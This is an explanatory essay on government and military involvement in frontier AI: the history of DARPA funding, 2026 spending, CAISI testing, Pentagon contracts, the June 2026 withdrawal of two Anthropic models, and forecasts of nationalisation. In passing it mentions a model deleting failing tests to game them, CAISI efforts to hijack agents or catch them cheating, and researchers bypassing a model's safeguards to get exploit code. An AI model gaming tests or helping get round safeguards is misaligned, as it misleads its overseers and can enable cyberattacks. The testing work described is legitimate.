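# Government and military involvement in frontier AI, and what it means for safety research and careers

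## Who builds frontier AI, and which government bodies deal with it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 the best-known examples are the models behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Private companies build these models, mostly in the United States. Governments buy, test and sometimes restrict them, and the customers now include military and intelligence agencies. Government involvement can change what people who work on AI safety study, what they may publish and who pays them.

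People in the field call a company that trains frontier models a frontier lab. The standard examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is Google's AI research arm. The word "lab" is a little misleading, since these are commercial firms with paying customers.

Safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, such as building a monitor that halts an AI agent before it wipes a hospital's records. Alignment is the branch of safety research that tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend, including when nobody is checking. For example, if a programmer asks a model to make some failing software tests pass, an aligned model repairs the software instead of deleting the tests, even if the programmer will never look.

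Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, often before release. For example, a tester might give a model a program with a hidden security flaw and see whether it can find the flaw and write code to exploit it. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, because a better prompt or better tools might have let it succeed.

### How the money moved

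AI research began with private money, but the military soon became its main funder. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American public support for computing, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop that launched the field, and firms such as IBM paid their own staff to attend. The Air Force paid for nearly all of Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that many regard as the first successful piece of AI. IBM's interest had cooled by about 1960. In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, opened an office for information processing. DARPA provided most of the American funding for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first head, justified the spending as a way to improve military command-and-control systems, but for the first ten to fifteen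 years researchers at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon could work with almost no concern for immediate applications. DARPA later tied its funding more closely to military uses. Between 1983 and 1993 the Pentagon spent about $1 billion on a single programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to a similar Japanese programme.

Public money also supported the neural network research that led to today's models. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart, who did much to revive the approach in the 1980s, relied on support from the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, according to the AAU, an association of American research universities. During the 2010s researchers found that neural networks kept improving as they grew, but larger networks needed more data and far more computing power. Training a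 leading model came to cost more than a university grant or an ordinary DARPA project could cover. Companies paid because they expected to sell the result. Google could draw on its profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic raised money from investors and rented much of their computing power from larger firms. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of short essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, describes the US government as a major buyer of systems that it didn't design, couldn't reproduce and would now struggle to give up. That description fits the models well, but the government paid for many of the ideas behind them.

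### Private and public spending in 2026

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Fortune*, 2026) puts the planned capital spending of five American technology companies at up to $828 billion for the year. Capital spending is money for lasting assets, here mainly data centres and the chips inside them. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, accounts for the remaining $88 billion.

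By comparison, the White House asked Congress for just over $2.8 billion for AI research and development across the federal government in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. The ratio is a little under 300 to 1. The request figure comes from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress on computing research. DARPA, once the field's main funder, accounts for about $242 million of the money that the Council classes as dedicated AI research, equal to about ten hours of Amazon's planned capital spending.

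The two totals measure different things, and their ratio exaggerates the gap in research spending. Much of the new data-centre capacity will serve paying customers rather than train frontier models, and some of the companies' capital spending has nothing to do with AI. The government's $2.8 billion is also a low figure, because it is a request. The National Science and Technology Council notes that agencies tend to spend more than they request in priority areas, and its estimates for 2025 come to about $4.2 billion. The government figure probably also omits secret work, since the Council names the National Security Agency as a participant but doesn't list it among the organisations whose budgets make up the Pentagon's total.

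In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched federal contracts for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found that agencies had committed $7.2 billion from September 2023 to March 2026. The same contracts could grow to $91.8 billion if agencies used every option in them, and the Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of that potential total. A keyword search will catch some contracts that have little to do with AI and miss others that depend on it, so the concentration in defence is more reliable than the dollar amounts. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (DefenseScoop, 2026), but that heading covers aircraft and supply lines as well as software.

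Counting more government funding narrows the gap but does not close it. The White House has pledged $5 billion for AI in science, according to Scientific American, and adding all of it to the research request would still leave the companies ahead by about 100 to 1. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025) puts the fiscal 2026 request for federal research across all fields at about $181.4 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts spending by four of the five companies, excluding SpaceX, at more than $210 billion between July and September alone.

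The United States could still afford to build frontier models itself, but Congress and successive presidents have put the money elsewhere. The country spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence, which Quiroz-Gutierrez points out is more than the five companies' combined capital spending.

### The government bodies

The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, is by far the largest federal buyer of AI. The Trump administration calls it the Department of War, so both names appear in official documents from 2026. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for getting data tools and AI into everyday use across the department, while DARPA funds research that may take years to become useful. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald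 J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

That fact sheet accompanied the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. NSPM-11 told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to make sure that no company could switch off or alter a system they depend on. It replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in October 2024.

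The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon. It intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer networks. Both kinds of work now involve AI companies. Under NSPM-11, the NSA's AI Security Center is to help willing firms protect their models from theft, including by "distillation", in which a rival trains a cheaper copy of a model on the original's answers. The president also told the NSA's director to help develop standard methods for testing AI in national security systems.

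The Energy Department is a civilian agency, but some of its work is military. Its national laboratories run some of the fastest supercomputers in the world, and three of them (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the department requested $1.41 billion for computing research outside the weapons programme for 2026, of which about $745 million was for large computing facilities and the software that runs on them. Few public bodies besides these laboratories can offer AI researchers serious computing power and long experience of handling secrets. In NSPM-11, President Trump also directed the department to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, its programme for applying AI to science.

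The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American civilian body that deals most directly with frontier labs. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has recently changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* uses the new name, while NIST's notices from the spring of 2026 still use CAISI.

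CAISI's staff evaluate the most capable models before release, and companies take part voluntarily. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes teams that do this work. One measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws, another tests their abilities in chemistry and biology, and a third tries to hijack AI agents or catch them cheating on their tasks. CAISI also examines foreign systems, such as the GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

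Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to such tests in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed (NIST, 2026). A public model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, and testers learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have helped. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. CAISI is therefore a civilian body in regular contact with military and intelligence agencies. It is small compared with them, and NIST as a whole requested only about $48 million for dedicated AI research in 2026.

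The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is CAISI's closest foreign counterpart. It is a civilian research body inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests frontier models and does its own safety research. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025.

Military, intelligence and civilian bodies all handle secret information. Governments classify information by marking it secret, at set levels, and limiting by law who may see it. To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, which is official permission that a government grants only after investigating their background. This requirement narrows the pool of researchers whom a defence body can hire.

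## What counts as government involvement, from buying to owning

A government can take part in frontier AI as a customer, a funder, a gatekeeper, a director or an owner. A customer buys a product that the company would have made anyway. If a navy office pays for chatbot accounts to summarise its maintenance logs, it can negotiate the price or switch to a rival, but it has little say in how the next model turns out. A funder pays for work that nobody has done yet, and usually has some influence over the topic. A gatekeeper tests models before release and may have the power to block them. A director decides what the developer works on. An owner holds some or all of the shares.

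A government often has one of these roles without another. The federal government owns Los Alamos, but a private contractor runs it. In the 1960s DARPA was the main funder of American AI research but did little to direct it. CAISI is only a weak gatekeeper, because companies can decline its tests. A government can also have several roles with the same company.

Four questions help to sort real cases: who pays, who sets the research aims, who can stop a release, and who can see inside. Seeing inside means more than using the product. An evaluator who gets a model without its safeguards sees more than the public does. Someone who can read the training records, or copy the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), sees far more again. The typical answers look like this:

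| Role | Who pays? | Who sets the research aims? | Who can stop a release? | Who can see inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The government, for use of the product | The company | The company | The company |
| Funder | The government, for the research | Both, by negotiation | Usually the developer | The funder gets reports |
| Gatekeeper | The company | The company | The government, if it has the legal power or enough leverage | Government testers, before release |
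| Director | Either | The government | Usually the government | The government, at least in part |
| Owner | The shareholders | Depends on voting rights | Depends on voting rights | Depends on the size and type of stake |

For safety research, a government's power to stop a release and its ability to see inside a lab probably matter more than the money it spends, since few government contracts are large enough to change a frontier lab's plans.

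### Soft nationalisation

Nationalisation normally means the state takes ownership of a company or an industry. In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis used the term "soft nationalisation" for a more gradual process, in which the US government gains control over frontier labs through rules, contracts and pressure while private investors keep their shares. The group listed thirteen sets of policy levers, and most sets range from mild to severe.

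Three of the sets concern management. Officials might station a permanent liaison inside a lab, take seats on its board or set up joint projects with it. Another four limit how a lab develops models, who its customers are, what those customers use the models for, and how much computing power it can use. Four more concern security, and include clearances and travel limits for staff, secrecy for research, protection against theft, and an off switch that a federal agency controls. The remaining two are financial, and range from special taxes and profit caps to minority stakes, "golden shares" that carry a veto over major decisions, and a complete buyout.

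A single kind of government involvement can vary greatly in severity. For example, the mildest limit on customers would only require a lab to tell the government who its major customers are, while the most severe would make a government agency the sole distributor of the model and let it decide who gets access.

Convergence Analysis presented this as an alternative to repeating the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The organisation thinks a literal repeat is unlikely. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion, so buying them whole is financially implausible. Taking only their AI labs would be easier, but the labs are closely tied to the rest of each business, and shareholders would fight in court. American officials also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI, and the government can probably get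 the security it wants through milder methods at much lower cost.

That last reason seems the strongest. The argument from cost applies less well to OpenAI and Anthropic, which aren't divisions of a larger company. A government might also take control of a lab's work in an emergency without buying the lab. The authors don't rule out full nationalisation, and they accept that "soft nationalisation" is a poor name for ordinary contracts and light oversight, which are common in many industries.

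Events since 2024 fit the general forecast that government control would grow without ownership, but they fit less well with a steady increase. In June 2026, the US government announced a voluntary scheme and, ten days later, forced two models off the market.

### The July 2025 Pentagon contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included combat, intelligence and logistics.

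The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief it on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading, including possible risks from future models. Google also agreed to report on the AI techniques of America's adversaries. Some of these briefings would take place in classified settings. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

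The Pentagon was both a customer and a funder here, because it paid for prototypes as well as access to existing models. The four contracts were small by the industry's standards. They total at most $800 million, about a thousandth of the capital spending that five American technology companies plan for 2026.

The research aims are harder to classify. Under the contracts, the exchange was expected to help refine frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, so military needs could affect the models themselves as well as the tools around them. The Intercept reports no clause that would let the Pentagon stop a public release, though the redactions may hide some terms. The companies learned about military plans, while the Pentagon relied largely on the companies' own briefings to learn about their models.

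The relationship grew closer in February 2026, when an amendment to OpenAI's contract provided for the company to place engineers inside the military. They could work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up deal without limits on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, which led to a long dispute with the Pentagon. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the contracts show much closer integration than outsiders had understood. That seems right, particularly for OpenAI, since engineers who work beside officers will hear what the military wants long before it appears in a contract.

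### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. Under the order, the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

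The scheme is voluntary, and the order says it is not intended to authorise mandatory licensing. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, presents it as a partnership with industry. But as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, the 30 days run until a release to trusted partners, and the order sets no date for public release. A developer and the government could agree to restrict a model to those partners indefinitely. Large firms might welcome this because they, unlike smaller rivals, would help write the rules.

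A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 came with strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. This applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary. It couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

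The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models could do the same things, and that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so outsiders had no official account to compare with the company's.

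Commerce eased the restrictions on 26 June for Anthropic's foreign employees and for some trusted partners using Mythos 5. It lifted them on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for future releases, and report malicious activity.

### Was it licensing?

For 18 days, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to have a licence to offer the models to foreigners. This didn't strictly contradict the executive order. The order's disclaimer begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only the voluntary scheme, not the government's powers under export law.

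Commerce's authority to do this under export law is doubtful. The department cited one provision on emerging technologies essential to national security and another on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's briefing, calls it unprecedented to use those provisions against every foreign national in every country.

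Using a model over the internet may also not count as an export. Export law restricts the "release" of controlled technology to foreigners, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a person who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce itself had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export, provided that no technology or source code changed hands. Commerce could reply that remote use lets foreign companies copy a model by distillation. But engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules on release to foreigners inside the United States still exempt finished programs. A writer at the legal site Lawfare found the government's export-control argument at least plausible on its face. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23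 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the United States now has a licensing system, meaning that developers in general need permission before they release a frontier model. Its publisher, the Center for American Progress, is a think tank that often opposes the administration. The best evidence for the claim is OpenAI's behaviour. The company had planned an open launch of its new GPT-5.6 model, but on 26 June it limited the model to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch in early July. OpenAI complied without receiving an export-control letter, though it had just seen how such a letter affected Anthropic.

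"Informal licensing" seems a fair name for what happened in June and July, because the government was able to delay releases without a published standard, a fixed timetable or a clear way to appeal. But two cases are weak evidence of a system, and OpenAI described its own restriction as a short-term step. OpenAI may also have shared the government's worries about cyberattacks, though the mere possibility of receiving a letter can influence what a company does.

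Much of the criticism is about those missing rules more than the power to block a release. Anthropic supports giving the government power to stop unsafe models, provided that Congress creates that power by statute and officials apply it openly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government acted arbitrarily and only after customers were using the models. Others would prefer that the government had no power to block releases. The James Madison Institute favours voluntary testing at CAISI and warns that any power over releases will become a political tool for whoever holds office next.

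The episode also gave the government more insight into a frontier lab. Anthropic promised designated officials expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, and assigned technical staff to work alongside government evaluators. It also promised computing power for government testing and research. This reverses the usual direction of payment, because the company is paying for part of the work of the people who check its models.

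### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. According to TRT World, the department is to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing, AI agents and the government's large scientific datasets. The order gave officials 90 days to list the available computing resources, including possible partnerships with industry, and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models.

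The government clearly directs the work here. It sets the aims and owns the national laboratories and much of the data. It is less clear who pays. Converge Digest found no budget or funding source in the order, only deadlines for assessments and a first working version, the last at 270 days. Congress would have to provide new money, or the department would have to take it from other work.

For frontier AI, the most important difference between the Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project is who controls the leading work. The government controlled the leading effort to build the bomb. The Genesis order gives the Energy Department authority over its own laboratories, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep control of their models and decide whether to cooperate. A researcher at a national laboratory might therefore work under close government direction without influencing how a frontier lab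 trains its next model.

### A public ownership stake

President Trump also raised the idea of a public ownership stake in AI in June 2026. If the government took a stake, its influence would depend much more on the rights attached to the shares than on how many it held.

Two recent deals in other industries show how much government stakes can differ in the control they give. In August 2025 the government agreed to take roughly a tenth of Intel, the chip maker. The stake was worth billions of dollars but came with no board seat and little formal control. Two months earlier the government had received a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. That share gave it vetoes over major decisions, such as closing plants or moving the headquarters, with almost no claim on the profits.

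A passive stake in a frontier lab would make the public a shareholder and might not affect safety research. It could also create a conflict of interest, because the government would profit from the release of models it tests. With a golden share, by contrast, officials could write a veto over releases into the company's own rules, and they would no longer need to stretch export law to block a release.

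### Z.ai and China's draft export controls

Chinese developers' ties to the state vary. Z.ai, whose GLM models CAISI has examined, began in 2019 as a spin-off from Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing. Its investors include the private technology companies Alibaba and Tencent as well as state-owned funds. In 2025 it took money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, and it sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The US Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist in January 2025, alleging that its research helped modernise China's military. Z.ai rejected the allegation.

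The Chinese state partly owns and funds Z.ai, alongside private investors. It also controls which AI services can be offered to the public, through a more formal process than the US government's. The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for publicly available services that could influence opinion. Outsiders know much less about who sets the company's research aims. A city fund's investment doesn't prove that the military directs the work, since the fund may want local jobs and a good return.

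In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models on computers abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt. The draft is narrower on remote use than the American letter of 12 June, which treated such use as an export. The draft is also public and applies to a whole industry, whereas the American letter went to one company and became public only when Bloomberg printed it. This doesn't mean that Chinese developers are freer overall, since export control is only one of the state's powers over them.

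### US policy in December 2026

The administration finished its voluntary framework for covered frontier models in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether a company that joins may still share models with foreign governments. A limit on such sharing could affect UK AISI, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

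Congress hasn't settled the matter either. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing by the Congressional Research Service, warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. It suggested that members of Congress consider whether to require testing before release. Lawmakers have since introduced bills on frontier models, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act.

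On 4 October President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency. Its members include the vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The group will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

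Clayton's appointment gives the intelligence agencies a larger role in AI policy. A few months earlier, the president had put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models the voluntary scheme covers. CAISI still does much of the civilian testing, but its parent agency is only consulted on the scheme's design. The task force has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

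## Why governments are expected to fund and direct advanced AI

By late 2026 the US government was buying frontier models, testing them and sometimes delaying their release, but private companies still paid for most of the work and decided what to build. Several forecasters expect governments to take over much of that role. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will give large military and economic advantages to whoever controls it.
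2. Governments will come to see this.
3. Private companies cannot supply the security, scale or legitimacy that such a technology needs.
4. Governments have the legal and financial means to step in.
5. So governments will fund and direct advanced AI.

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the United States would have some kind of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended in its *2024 Report to Congress* that lawmakers fund a programme like the Manhattan Project. All twelve commissioners approved the report.

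Both had artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind. The Commission defines AGI as AI that at least matches people in every kind of thinking and beats the smartest people at every task. This demanding definition is close to what other writers call superintelligence.

The expectation that governments will fund and direct advanced AI combines two claims that need separate evidence. DARPA funded early AI work but gave it little direction. A government can also exercise power over AI without funding or directing research, as the Commerce Department did when it forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. A large contract therefore doesn't prove that the state is directing AI, nor does a control on releases prove that the state will fund it.

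### Premise 1: advanced AI will give large advantages

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for this premise. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their economic argument is that AI agents can do the work of skilled staff, so a country with enough chips can turn money directly into labour. National power would then depend less on population and more on a country's supply of advanced chips and the quality of its AI systems.

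On the military side, the paper distinguishes two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals in anything short of nuclear war, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a whole country's infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also defeat their nuclear deterrent, perhaps by tracking every missile submarine and mobile launcher. The paper argues that AI could lead to both because it would speed up research in general. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, the copies would make a decade of progress in a year.

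History gives some reason to expect a slower effect. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out in a 2020 online discussion that general-purpose technologies tend to produce their benefits late. Engineers built the first serious electric motors in the mid-nineteenth century, but electricity did little for productivity until the early twentieth. Computers had no noticeable effect on productivity growth until the 1990s. If AI follows the same pattern, a country with a lead of a year or two might gain little before its rivals caught up. Military hardware also takes time, since even a brilliant design for a submarine detector is no use until someone has built the sensors, laid them across an ocean and tested them.

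Garfinkel acknowledged that AI might bring an unusually dramatic acceleration. Cyber operations are also a partial exception to the pattern, since a software attack needs no factory. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, cites reports from June 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. So the modest version of the premise seems well supported. It is still speculative that one country could gain a strategic monopoly, but a government that fears this might act before there is proof.

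### Premise 2: governments will come to see this

Aschenbrenner expects governments to notice late and then move very fast, as he says they did with Covid and the atomic bomb. In late February 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved emergency spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, but the first advisory committee achieved little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his experiments. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. American officials ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December.

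The same examples can support the opposite worry, that governments will notice too late to influence what happens. More than two years passed between Einstein's letter and the full-scale effort, and frontier labs now release several generations of models in that time. If AI systems start to improve themselves, the important decisions might be made before officials have organized a response.

Officials may also see the power of AI without seeing its dangers. In an interview with Axios (2025), Commissioner Michael Kuiken said he had urged his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. This argument for caution about China doesn't depend on evidence of a Chinese AGI project. The introduction to the Commission's report mentions AI only as one of several industries, along with batteries and aviation, that China subsidises heavily. Asked whether humans might lose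 control of AGI, Kuiken accepted that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. A government that thinks this way might fund AGI generously and spend little on safety research.

By the end of 2026 this was the best supported of the four premises. The president had told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and had put the director of national intelligence in charge of a task force on the subject. But the June executive order identifies the most sensitive models by their ability to carry out cyber operations. American officials clearly believe that AI can break into computers, but it is less clear that they expect systems better than people at everything. The task force's name, the "Super Intelligence Force", is weak evidence that they do.

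### Premise 3: companies can't supply security, scale or legitimacy

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone makes a government project necessary. If Chinese spies can copy a lab's weights, the lab loses its lead, and its safety precautions no longer protect anyone because the thieves needn't follow them. He expects that keeping spies out will require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, work inside secure rooms, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for data centres. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research institute RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

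However, a government can help protect AI companies without controlling them. Banks depend on the police without becoming public bodies, and under NSPM-11 the NSA is to help AI companies only if they are willing. The strongest counterargument is that help with security can turn into direction. If officials decide who may work on a model, where those people may work and whom they may talk to, the officials are already managing much of the lab.

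The argument that advanced AI will need government funding because of its scale has weakened. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 percent of US GDP at their peaks, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. That share would now be about $100 billion a year, and five American technology companies planned to spend up to eight times as much on capital projects in 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that companies are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects". Companies might still struggle to finance the trillion-dollar cluster of chips that Aschenbrenner expects. For now, they need the government's help with power connections, building permits and access to foreign markets more than they need its money.

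Legitimacy is about who should command such a powerful technology. Aschenbrenner compares a private superintelligence to a nuclear arsenal commanded by a chief executive. He argues that courts, elections and a military chain of command have kept dangerous power in check for centuries, whereas AI labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He probably means OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Critics of the defence establishment share this worry. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the public can't leave something like a weapon of mass destruction to oligarchs.

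Adam Thierer objects, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control. If such calls are routine, they are weak evidence of what governments will do. Government control also may not bring legitimacy. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes in Nguyen and Horowitz of growing concerns that parts of the Trump administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets. Aschenbrenner would have the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, partly because Congress knew nothing of the Manhattan Project. Senate confirmation might add legitimacy, but it wouldn't make a project more likely, because governments often don't do things they have every right to do.

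Security is therefore the strongest of the premise's three reasons to expect more government involvement. It is a reason to expect government control over staff and facilities rather than public funding.

### Premise 4: governments have the means

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president wide powers over American industry. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, the government can use it to make companies accept contracts that national defence requires, and to control how essential materials and services reach the market. If officials claimed most of the advanced AI chips, other developers might not have enough left to train a frontier model. The government would then have a near-monopoly without buying any companies. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the same law for a milder purpose, to make developers report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked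 the order in January 2025.

Officials may not need a formal order. Two people from a defence agency could visit each lab and ask for regular updates on its progress. A lab could refuse, but export and secrecy laws give the government many ways to penalize it for refusing.

Money is the simpler half of the premise, since the Covid spending showed that Congress can find trillions of dollars in an emergency.

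Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether the government could use the Defense Production Act so broadly, especially without support from Congress or the courts. The Cairo Review adds that a direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, intellectual property and the constitution that could not be settled quickly. A clumsy seizure could also damage the labs' cloud contracts, energy deals and relationships with millions of customers.

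Researchers are harder to command than companies. The Defense Production Act's power to compel contracts excludes employment contracts, so the government could order a lab to do a piece of work, but the people who understood it could resign. The case for expecting governments to fund AI and control its release is therefore much stronger than the case for expecting them to command research directly.

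### Why a government might stop short of directing

Even if all four premises are true, a government could still decide to buy AI rather than lead its development. In the 2020 discussion, an anonymous participant argued to Garfinkel that governments had to become experts in nuclear technology to get nuclear weapons, but can buy AI weapons from contractors. And since countries compete mainly through their economies, a government gains more by supporting its own AI companies than by building models itself.

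Garfinkel made a more modest forecast than Aschenbrenner. He accepted that private companies might keep funding most AI research and that governments might do little of it themselves. But he expected governments to become much more active if AI began to pose serious security threats, because only a state can make binding safety rules, sign international agreements or put enormous sums into research. His argument suggests that governments will exercise power over AI, but not particularly that they will build it in their own laboratories.

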